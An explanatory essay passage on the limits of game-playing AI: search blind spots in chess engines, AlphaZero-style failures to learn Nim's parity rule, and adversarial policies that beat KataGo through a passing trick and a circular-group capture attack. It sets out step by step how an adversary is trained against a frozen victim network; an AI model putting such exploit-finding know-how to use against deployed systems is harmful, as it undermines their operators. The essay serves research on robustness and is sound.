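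All ten players searched each puzzle separately. To choose one answer, a rule kept the players whose best evaluations were within a small margin of the highest, then took the most cautious of them. As the table shows, the team beat AlphaZero on all four sets. The difficulty was often in choosing the right player. On Hard Talkchess, at least one player found the answer for 84 per cent of puzzles, while the rule chose the correct answer for 78 per cent.

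Some of this gain comes from running ten searches instead of one. But in a separate test on the Lichess puzzles, different players solved more than the best player did with repeated searches, so diversity also contributed. The Penrose result is less certain, because the difference between 45 and 50 per cent is two or three puzzles and each system had only one full-scale training run. The team of players also gained 50 Elo over AlphaZero in ordinary games, partly because some players handled particular openings better.

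### When search fails

Search can't correct an error if the consequences appear only at depths it doesn't reach. A locked position may offer dozens of safe moves at every turn, and the game becomes a draw only after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Until a line reaches that point, the program has to rely on the network's estimate, which may still count the extra queen as an advantage. In the original Penrose position, AlphaZero's network wrongly predicted a win for White, and its search changed this to a loss, which was also wrong. Starting some training games with the fifty-move count already well advanced raised the retrained program's Penrose score from 96 to 100 per cent, which is consistent with the distance to the draw being part of the problem.

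The other failure can happen even when the punishment is close. AlphaZero's search chooses moves by Q + U, so a move to which the network gives very little probability may never get a proper look. Suppose the program is considering a move that allows a winning queen sacrifice. The opponent's ordinary reply is worth 0.1 to the opponent, and the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.001. Let N be the number of visits to this position, let the constant in U be 1.25, and ignore the ordinary reply's own small bonus. In the version described by Zahavy and colleagues, an unexamined move starts with Q = 0, so the sacrifice gets its first visit when

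1.25 × 0.001 × √N > 0.1,

which takes 6,400 visits. The network then evaluates the new position at −0.8 for the opponent, who is a queen down. A second visit requires

−0.8 + (1.25 × 0.001 × √N) / 2 > 0.1,

or about 2.1 million visits. If the win becomes visible only a few moves later, the second visit won't reveal it either. With a probability of 0.1, the first visit would come at once and the second after about 207. The search needed for that second look grows with the inverse square of the probability: a hundredfold drop in probability requires 10,000 times as many visits. Some programs, including AlphaZero, slowly raise the constant during a search, which shortens the wait but doesn't remove the problem.

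Self-play can preserve this kind of error. At 800 simulations per move, the search never visits the sacrifice in the example, so the move's training target is zero and training does not push the network to rate it higher. Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson in which Leela often missed fortress solutions because it had not explored them enough, even after a million simulations. Making it consider more of its candidate moves helped. Stockfish uses a different search, but it also saves time by examining moves that look bad less fully. Crystal's developer changed some of the rules for doing this because they caused occasional blindness.

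### Whether an opponent can force these errors

An opponent can exploit these failures only by bringing them about from the opening position, while the engine chooses every other move. Some of the Penrose puzzles contain more bishops than any normal game could produce, but ordinary fortresses do occur in games. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes two games between Stockfish and Leela that ended in a fortress with a rook holding out against a queen. In one, Stockfish's evaluation showed a win for a while. The organisers chose the openings, so these games don't show that a player could steer an engine into a fortress at will.

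Chess also has a wide drawing margin. A player can stand slightly worse for much of the game and still draw, so an opponent wins only if the player makes an error large enough to turn a draw into a loss. The TCEC organisers use uneven openings, each played twice with colours reversed, because strong engines would otherwise draw too often. In the Season 14 final, 81 of the 100 games were still draws. By Season 29 the number had fallen to 36, so an engine has less margin for error when it starts from a difficult position.

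If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, an engine that allows a draw has lost nothing by the equilibrium measure of exploitability. A misjudged fortress matters by that measure only if the engine takes too many risks trying to win. This happened in 2008, when the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position and offering material until the program overreached. Zahavy and colleagues report that such successes became rarer as engines improved, although Nakamura more recently drew with a modern engine, Mittens, using similar tactics. Allowing a far weaker opponent to draw is still a weakness worth knowing about, even though it doesn't count toward exploitability.

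A more systematic test would train an opponent against a frozen engine, as Timbers and colleagues did with their own chess version of AlphaZero. They failed to exploit its later versions, but an exploit may still exist, and their result is little evidence about Leela or Stockfish on tournament hardware. Draws could help train such an opponent by marking progress towards a win, but it might then settle for drawing. In Go, adversaries have beaten programs even at high levels of search, so strong results against ordinary opponents don't rule out a similar weakness in chess.

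## The view that the learner must be able to represent the deciding rule: Nim

Search helps a chess program because its network is roughly right about most positions. The fifth view concerns games where one exact rule decides the result. In these games, a network that hasn't learned the rule may give the search no useful guidance. Nim is a good test because a short calculation finds every winning move, so researchers can check each choice a program makes.

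### The complete solution

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player takes at least one counter from a single heap, and may take the whole heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same legal moves in every position, unlike chess, where each player moves only their own pieces.

To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. Each column of the total is 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The total is called the nim-sum. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it is 2:

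| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 makes the nim-sum zero and wins. No other move wins, because making the sum zero by changing either of the other heaps would require adding counters.

A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can do so again on every later turn. The opponent must change exactly one heap, which changes at least one column and makes the sum nonzero. The player then picks a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flips its digits in all the odd columns. This always makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so this player takes the last counter.

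In the lost position 1, 4, 5, removing any one counter gives the next player a won position. Seeing only part of the board doesn't help tell whether a position is lost. If the visible heaps are 4 and 5, and a third heap is equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7, the player to move is lost only if it holds 1, a chance of one in eight. If the visible heaps are 4 and 4, the player is lost only if the third holds 0, which is also a chance of one in eight. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

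### AlphaZero-style training on larger boards

In *Impartial Games* (2022, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on three Nim boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The second added a heap of 11, and the third added heaps of 11 and 13. The programs used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The input was a row of numbers, with a 1 for each counter, a 0 for each removed counter and a −1 between heaps.

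They checked whether the value estimate told won positions from lost ones. The last column below gives the score for calling every position a win, calculated from the nim-sum and assuming the test positions are an even sample.

| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Value accuracy | Always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
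| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis interpret the decline as a fall toward chance. But only a tenth of the five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so the 90 per cent score is weak evidence that the network had learned anything about the rule. Its choice of moves is a better test. The network's top-rated move was a winning one much more often than a random move would be on five heaps, but only slightly more often on seven.

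How much search helped depended on the probabilities the network initially gave each move. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take all 10. The four moves the network rated highest all lose, but it gave the top one a probability of only 47 per cent. The winning move received 0.3 per cent of the search's visits after 1,024 simulations, 54 per cent after 65,536 and 99 per cent after 4.2 million.

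With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move reduces the 9 to 2. The network assigned a probability of 97.4 per cent to reducing it to 1, which loses. In 4.2 million simulations, the search visited the winning move about nine times. The value estimate correctly rated the move to 1 as losing, but it was presumably wrong about the winning move too, since otherwise the search would have returned to it.

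On the seven-heap starting board, three of the 49 moves win. They reduce the 9 to 6, the 11 to 4 or the 13 to 2. The network rated all moves about equally and valued the resulting positions near zero. After 4.2 million simulations, the winning moves in the two largest heaps had 0.65 and 1.15 per cent of the visits, less than the 2 per cent that an even split would give them. (For the heap of 9, the paper tracks a losing move by mistake.)

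Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on the five-heap board to find out whether the network or the training method was at fault. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stored move probabilities and a value separately for each position. The table chose the right move in about 80 per cent of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. This suggests that the training games covered the small board well enough, and that the network failed to generalise from them.

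In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best play is then to remove one counter at a time, and the network learned this within ten rounds of training. This result rules out a basic fault in the code, but the altered game is so much easier that the result provides little evidence about parity in particular.

The training was also small by AlphaZero's standards, and the network had a single recurrent layer of 128 units. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not test network designs and settings exhaustively, and that they aimed to diagnose the difficulty rather than prove that the method can't master Nim.

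### Winning games without learning the rule

The seven-heap program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. During that rise, its network still chose moves almost at random, judged by the nim-sum.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. The seven-heap program was neither, because it missed the winning moves on the starting board.

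The champion and expert levels can be far apart, as on a board with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, because the players must then take the single counters one at a time and the first player gets the last one. A program that always starts from this board could therefore become a champion by memorising one move. With 99 single counters, the winning move is to take only one counter from the heap of 2. An expert has to know whether the number of single counters is odd or even, but the program never needs to learn this. Ordinary matches can't distinguish the true rule from one that agrees with it only in familiar positions. Go networks seem to learn the latter kind of rule for groups of stones.

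### Why networks find parity hard

The parity of a string of binary digits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each column of the nim-sum is a parity. Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. This works well when simple features of the input are at least slightly correlated with the answer. In random strings, a feature that ignores even one of the relevant digits has no correlation with parity.

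*Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarises a proof by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah that makes this precise. There are 2^n possible parity rules for strings of n digits, one for each choice of which digits count. The variance of the gradient across these rules is at most C/2^n, where C doesn't depend on the rule. For long strings, the gradient is therefore almost the same whichever rule is correct, so the network has almost nothing to learn from. In the experiments that accompanied the proof, a standard network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 digits.

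Other kinds of training data make parity easier. If each digit is 1 with probability p, changing one digit from 0 to 1 changes the chance of an odd total by

(1 − 2p)^(n − 1).

This is zero for p = 0.5. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, it is about 0.14, which is large enough for a network to detect. Training can start with such sparse strings and move on to denser ones, an approach called curriculum learning. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that this has advantages over training on the full mixture from the start. Nim supplies sparse examples naturally because the board empties during play.

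But the examples also need correct labels. In their 2023 experiments, Zhou and Riis trained an LSTM on a mixture of sparse and dense strings and labelled some of them with the wrong parity. To imitate self-play, they reduced the share of wrong labels as the network improved. With strings of length 20, the network could still learn when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong at the start, but with length 100 it could not learn when more than 5 per cent were.

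### Why self-play doesn't correct the estimates

AlphaZero learns values from final results, so it labels a position as a win if the player to move went on to win the game, and as a loss otherwise. Because the players alternate, about half the labels are wins. On the seven-heap board, though, the player to move can force a win from nearly 94 per cent of positions. If the training positions were spread evenly over all possible positions, at least 44 per cent of the labels would be wrong. Actual training positions are not spread evenly, but weak players constantly turn won positions into lost ones, so the labels will still be very unreliable.

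Self-play still produces wrong labels after a program has been trained. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) had an AlphaZero-style program play itself at Connect Four and checked the games against a perfect solver. In 14 per cent of the positions where the player to move would lose under perfect play, that player went on to win.

The move probabilities don't improve either. If the network assigns every position a value near zero and every move the same probability, the search doesn't favor any move. On the seven-heap board, 100 simulations give each of the 49 opening moves about two visits. The training target is then nearly uniform, which is what the network already predicts.

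The search provides reliable information only near the end of a game, where it can reach the last counter. In chess or Go, similar positions usually have similar values, so the network can apply what it learns there to earlier positions. In Nim, changing a position by one counter may reverse its value. Without the general rule, the network has to learn positions individually, and six heaps have 12 times as many positions as five, while seven have 14 times as many as six.

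Search can still correct the network's errors in small cases. Zhou and Riis built a chess position whose pawn moves imitate a simple version of Nim with heaps of 3 and 2. Leela's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50 per cent and the winning one 21 per cent, but the search ranked the winning move higher after examining only three positions.

### How far the result extends

The Sprague–Grundy theorem assigns a number to each position in a finite impartial game where the player who makes the last move wins. A position with no moves gets 0. Any other position gets the smallest whole number not assigned to any position one move away. For example, if a player can move to positions numbered 0, 1 and 3, the current position gets 2 and is equivalent to a Nim heap of two counters. Zhou and Riis conclude that the difficulties they found extend to impartial games in general.

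This conclusion is too broad. The theorem gives the equivalent heap but doesn't determine how hard that heap is to calculate, and a player can win a single heap simply by taking all of it. Parity becomes an obstacle when a game splits into many independent parts and the player has to combine their numbers. Riis (2024) accepts in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that not every impartial game involves this task, and that in some games finding the numbers is the harder problem.

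Kong and colleagues' experiments with Chomp, another impartial game, support the narrower claim. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top-left corner loses. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, agents trained with standard AlphaZero played a winning move whenever one existed. On a square board, the first player can win by leaving a single row and column of equal length and then mirroring the opponent's moves.

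No such simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general. The program matched the solver's choice in 61 per cent of winning positions on a 9×10 board and 47 per cent on a 10×11 board. It got the first move wrong in all 60 test games on each board. An extra column can evidently affect the program's performance more than whether the game is impartial.

Connect Four is not an impartial game, but none of 60 games matched the solver at every move there either. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the solver also scores faster wins higher.

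### Ways around the obstacle

Riis proves that networks of fixed depth and reasonable size, with weights and thresholds confined to a fixed range, can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks. The LSTM in the 2022 experiments reads the board step by step, and Zhou and Riis chose it because such a network can compute parity. The LSTM's failure is therefore better evidence about what self-play teaches than about what the network could represent.

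One remedy is to change the input. Riis trained a network on 20-heap Nim, with heap sizes in binary and a million examples labelled with the correct moves. The network found a winning move about 8 per cent of the time when its input was only the current board, and 99.998 per cent of the time when the input also included the board before the opponent's move.

The earlier board helps because its nim-sum was always zero in these examples. If the opponent reduces a heap of 5 to 4, the nim-sum becomes 1, and reducing a heap of 3 to 2 restores zero. The network only has to compare the two boards and find a matching change. But comparing boards doesn't give it a way to reach zero in the first place, and the training used perfect labels instead of self-play. Kong and colleagues tried showing recent boards during self-play at Chomp. The program's accuracy fell to 48 per cent on the 9×10 board and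 stayed about the same on the larger one.

A second remedy is intermediate computation. If both players always remove one counter, the winner shows whether the total number of counters is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Riis designed similar playing rules for the other digits and trained a network to imitate them. By playing out up to four such games from each position, the program correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost. With only the first rule, it got 77 per cent right. Here too, a human who knew the solution designed the steps. A recurrent network could instead keep a running nim-sum as it reads the heaps, but Riis only describes how to construct such a network and doesn't train one.

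Better labels can also help without any change to the network. Kong and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the solver's moves in Chomp. The program then played all 60 test games perfectly on the 10×11 board, and 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. The network could evidently represent good play that self-play alone had not taught it. Yet it still chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves on the 10×11 board, even though it had played perfectly from the starting position.

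A learner that writes programs might avoid the difficulty, since a few lines of code can calculate the nim-sum for any number of heaps. It would still have to discover the rule, but it could check a candidate rule against small boards that it can solve completely. Zhou and Riis propose combining networks with a separate module for logic, or letting a player perform calculations as well as moves. They tested neither proposal.

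## How weak adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

The Nim programs had small networks and little training, which may explain some of their failures. Go is a much harder test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned from nearly 57 million games of self-play. Their best adversary lost to a novice, but it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human.

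### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. Under the rules common in computer Go, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White also gets a few points, called komi, because Black moves first.

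An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once, so the group always keeps a liberty. A group without two eyes has to make them, connect to a safe group, or capture some of the stones around it before its liberties run out.

A circular group is a closed ring of connected stones, usually with enemy stones inside and outside it. Suppose the stones inside have two eyes and the ring has none. The ring can't capture the stones inside, so it will die unless it makes eyes, breaks out or captures something outside. If the ring has eight liberties left, the opponent needs eight moves to capture it, and its owner gets a turn after each of the first seven. Go players learn to count liberties early, so a person would normally notice the danger in time. The papers call such a ring a cyclic group and the attack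 on it the cyclic attack.

### Earlier attacks

Training an adversary against a frozen player had already worked in 2020, when Gleave and colleagues used it to attack simulated humanoid robots. According to Wang and colleagues, those victims were not superhuman, and an adversary in such settings can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions.

Lan and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo by adding two apparently meaningless moves to the board. These could make it play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits, even though they barely changed its evaluation at 800 visits. The test is weak because an opponent can't normally add stones for both sides. KataGo's input also includes recent moves, so the added moves made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

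Timbers and colleagues came closer with their learned best responses. In Go, their attacker won 90 per cent of games against their version of AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. That version had never played a human or KataGo, and outsiders couldn't test it because it was proprietary. Wang and colleagues estimated that at 800 visits it played at a level between strong professional and slightly superhuman. An attack on KataGo would be more convincing because anyone can download KataGo and check the result.

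### How the adversary learns

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't read or use its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

1. **Freeze the victim.** KataGo's weights stay fixed, so it can't adapt to the adversary.
2. **Start from scratch.** The adversary's network begins with random weights. It is also small, and needs about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's network to evaluate a position. Starting from random weights encourages the adversary to explore for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong conventional player.
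3. **Play the victim.** The adversary plays KataGo and learns only from the positions where it was the adversary's turn. Learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to copy KataGo.
4. **Search with the victim's replies.** On its own turns within the search, the adversary chooses moves in much the same way as AlphaZero. On KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network and draws a reply from the move probabilities. If KataGo's network gives a blunder a probability of 70 per cent, the search will follow that blunder about 70 per cent of the time.
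5. **Raise the difficulty.** The adversary starts against an early version of KataGo and moves to a stronger one each time its win rate passes 50 per cent. After it has reached the strongest network, KataGo also starts to search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072. The adversary then has to win 75 per cent of games before each increase.

An ordinary self-play search would use the adversary's network for both sides, so it would predict that KataGo replies as the adversary would. Step 4 avoids this mistake but models KataGo as playing without search. Simulating KataGo exactly would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

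The gradual increase in difficulty gives the adversary some wins to learn from, which Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker may have lacked. The adversary can also learn something about Go from games it loses, because KataGo's training method trains the network to predict things such as who will own each point at the end.

### The passing trick

The first adversary exploited how games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules mostly count the board as it stands. The adversary built a secure area in one corner and left scattered stones in the large areas KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring the empty points around them.

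This adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The exploit resembles the one that Timbers and colleagues found in AlphaZero.

One objection is that KataGo had won by human standards. Wang and colleagues reply that they had disabled KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. The loss was therefore a real failure, but a narrow one, and the attack works only when KataGo uses little or no search. According to their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they patched KataGo to force the adversary to learn something more interesting.

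The patch stops KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own secure territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patch hardly changed KataGo's ordinary strength. At 2,048 visits, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original. But the patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions every move loses stones and passing is best. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their next adversary against the original KataGo as well.

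### The attack on circular groups

The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
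| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

For most of a typical game, KataGo's value estimate puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapses too late for KataGo to recover, often one move before the capture. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on the project website, the adversary usually won by more than 100 points.

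The last row of the table is the most important test of the view that search makes up for a network's errors. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it still loses most games to an opponent using less than a ten-thousandth as many visits. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 13 points either way, but even the low end of that range is above half.

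More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but much less than it helps against ordinary opponents. Increasing search from 4,096 to 10 million visits improved KataGo's results against the adversary by about 460 Elo points. Wang and colleagues estimated that a 50-fold increase in search gives an earlier KataGo network about 834 points in ordinary play. If that trend continued, the increase to 10 million visits would add roughly 1,700 points. The comparison is rough because the trend may flatten and KataGo ran the largest searches in a way that makes each visit less useful. Even so, the gap suggests that KataGo lacks inference-compute robustness.

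The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and more search didn't help it, so it evidently wasn't winning by looking further ahead than KataGo. An odd strategy isn't enough by itself either. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written attacks, and none worked well against the patched version.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a V100, at most 14 per cent of the 15,881 or more that KataGo's training took. An earlier version of the adversary used 7.6 per cent as much compute as KataGo and already won 94 per cent of its games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. A still earlier one used 4.7 per cent and won about 65 per cent. The adversary played fewer than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo had, but the later games took a lot of compute because KataGo was searching so deeply.

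KataGo's developers started adding circular-group positions to its training in December 2022, and the adversary then almost stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against an updated KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These figures probably understate how vulnerable these programs are, because the adversary's search still modelled its opponent's replies on KataGo's. The adversary also did poorly against a very early version of KataGo, so the details of the attack matter.

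A person can adapt the method more easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then attacked several programs without any computer assistance. The results are on *Human games*, another page of the project website:

- Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and then the strongest bot available on the online Go server KGS. In the remaining game Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.
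- Pelrine beat the same bot after giving it nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose, whoever the opponent was.
- Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the method against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. These wins rule out the possibility that the adversary had just memorised one sequence of moves that confuses one network. An attacker also doesn't need access to the target program, since Pelrine learned the method from games against KataGo and used it on Leela Zero.

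### A loop of three players

The adversary is a poor Go player in general. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. This completes a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

The adversary's 97.3 per cent win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits would place it about 620 Elo points above that program, and even further above every human. But its games against a novice would place it near the bottom of the Elo scale.

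Two games are a small sample, and the adversary's search assumed that Wang would play like KataGo. The team expected that modeling him more accurately would make no difference, because the adversary already transferred poorly between versions of KataGo. They also let the public play the adversary on KGS for a month, and other novices beat it too.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, which shows that it wins by exploiting something specific to programs like KataGo. If it had also beaten strong humans, the simplest explanation would be that the team had found a more efficient way to train a Go program.

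### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap and beat it 2–1 in Seoul after losing the first game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opens by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already done so by 2023. Neither that headline nor the headline of the Korean report by 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, mentions the handicap, although the Korean report's photo caption does.

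Shin started each game with two black stones already on the board, which is a small handicap for an amateur but a large one at this level. White received only half a point of komi. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, this put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the final game, with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning. Shin had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the second game.

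The Go teacher Nate Morse described another concession in an interview with Lantz, in *go lives*. KataGo has a mode for handicap games, in which it plays more aggressively because it assumes its opponent can't search as deeply. The organisers had turned this mode down somewhat. Morse still thought the result remarkable. He said FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its casual two-stone games against professionals, though those games allow only a minute per move.

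Shin doesn't appear to have used the circular-group attack. His plan was to protect his lead and avoid fighting, and the final game was mostly a contest over territory. The scores also suggest ordinary play. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second and 7 in the third. When KataGo loses a large ring, it usually loses the game by far more than Shin's margins.

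Shin prepared specifically for KataGo. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated opening sequence that fills much of one corner and leaves less room for a comeback. Go programs used to misplay this opening, but developers have since trained them on it. According to Morse, KataGo played as if the complications would trouble its opponent, but Shin had memorised the right answers from KataGo itself. Shin's preparation was clever, but KataGo's play there was nothing like the collapse of a large ring.

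The day after the match, Shin said in an interview with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that games without a handicap were still too difficult for humans. He had chosen the two-stone handicap himself and didn't claim to have overtaken KataGo.

### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

Pelrine's wins started an argument about whether Go programs should be called superhuman. Critics say a program can't be superhuman at Go if people can reliably beat it under the normal rules. The attack uses only legal moves, and a human can carry it out without a computer. It also exposes a mistake that a human would avoid, so KataGo fails the test of human-robustness proposed by Tseng and colleagues. Someone who lost a large ring of stones this way would watch for the attack in the next game, but a program that is no longer being trained keeps making the same mistake.

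Those who defend calling these programs superhuman mean that they are strong against people who play ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues treat a 90 per cent win rate against the best human as strongly superhuman. They estimate KataGo's rating from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four leading professionals and from matches between programs. By their estimate, KataGo plays like a weak professional without search. With 512 visits, it is more than 600 Elo points above the top human of the time, who would therefore win only about 2 per cent of even games.

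This chain of ratings assumes that strategic cycles don't affect the comparisons, and the adversary shows how badly that assumption can fail. But Shin's match provides separate evidence of KataGo's strength. Shin, the best human player, needed a large head start to win and thinks an even match would be hopeless. Morse calls KataGo "100% superhuman" and credits the difference mainly to judgement. He thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo was much better at telling which of two quite different positions was better.

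The exploit was very hard to find. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played and studied with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used this weakness before their work. Pelrine learned it from an adversary that had taken more than 2,000 GPU-days to train. Once someone has found the method, however, others can use it with little effort, so the difficulty of finding it offers little protection.

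"Superhuman" accurately describes these programs' average strength, as defenders of the word say, but critics are right that it suggests more than that. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo by playing well. Pelrine, an amateur, could give a version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win, because it misjudged the one kind of group that Pelrine was trying to create.

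## Why Go programs misjudge circular groups, and whether training can cure it

Different teams trained KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo separately, yet all three misjudge groups that close into a ring. Pelrine's wins don't explain why, but researchers have considered four possible reasons. The networks' architecture may focus too much on local patterns. Circular groups may be too rare in self-play for a network to learn about them. A program that plays only itself may never meet an opponent who tries to create a circular group. Or deep learning in general may produce shortcuts that fail in unusual cases. These explanations overlap but suggest different cures, several of which researchers have tried.

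### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's developer, David Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the networks learn something like the following procedure. They start anywhere on a group, move along it in every direction, and add up the liberties and eyes until they reach the ends. If the total is high enough, they treat the group as safe. A circular group has no ends, so the networks would keep going around it and count the same liberties repeatedly.

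Suppose a long, thin black group has five liberties, three to the left of the starting stone and two to the right. Walking along the group in both directions and adding up the liberties gives the correct total, 3 + 2 = 5. If the group instead forms a ring with five liberties, the clockwise walk passes all five and the anticlockwise walk passes the same five, so the total is 10. A second lap in each direction raises it to 20.

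The miscount matters when two groups are racing to capture each other. If the white stones around the ring have seven liberties, and the two groups share none, White needs five moves to capture and Black needs seven, so White wins even if Black moves first. But if the program counts 10 liberties for the ring instead of five, Black seems to be well ahead and has no reason to defend. Eyes can be double-counted in the same way, because a ring with one eye meets it from both directions. The group would then seem permanently safe, as a group with two eyes is.

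Wu called this explanation an oversimplification, and it is a guess based on how the networks behave. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's internal workings, suggests looking for a liberty-counting mechanism that would explain the attack. Finding one would be much stronger evidence than the networks' behavior.

A network would learn this rule easily and have trouble unlearning it. Wu estimated that the rule works on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the network can still judge the group correctly, because some circular groups do have enough liberties or eyes. The networks also handle small loops, such as the stones around a single eye. Training therefore puts little pressure on a network to replace the rule with a more complicated one, just as a Nim program can keep winning with a rule that holds only in familiar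 positions.

Rings also break a rule of thumb that human players use. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explained that an eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy it, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a shape called a two-headed dragon, whose stones form a loop through two eyes that both look false. Each part of the loop touches both eyes, so it always has a second liberty and the opponent can't capture it. People find this confusing at first but usually understand it once someone explains it.

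Wu had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on circular groups a couple of years before writing the forum post, and both had a lot of trouble. So the misjudgement was not entirely new, but the adversary was the first program to steer games into such positions.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

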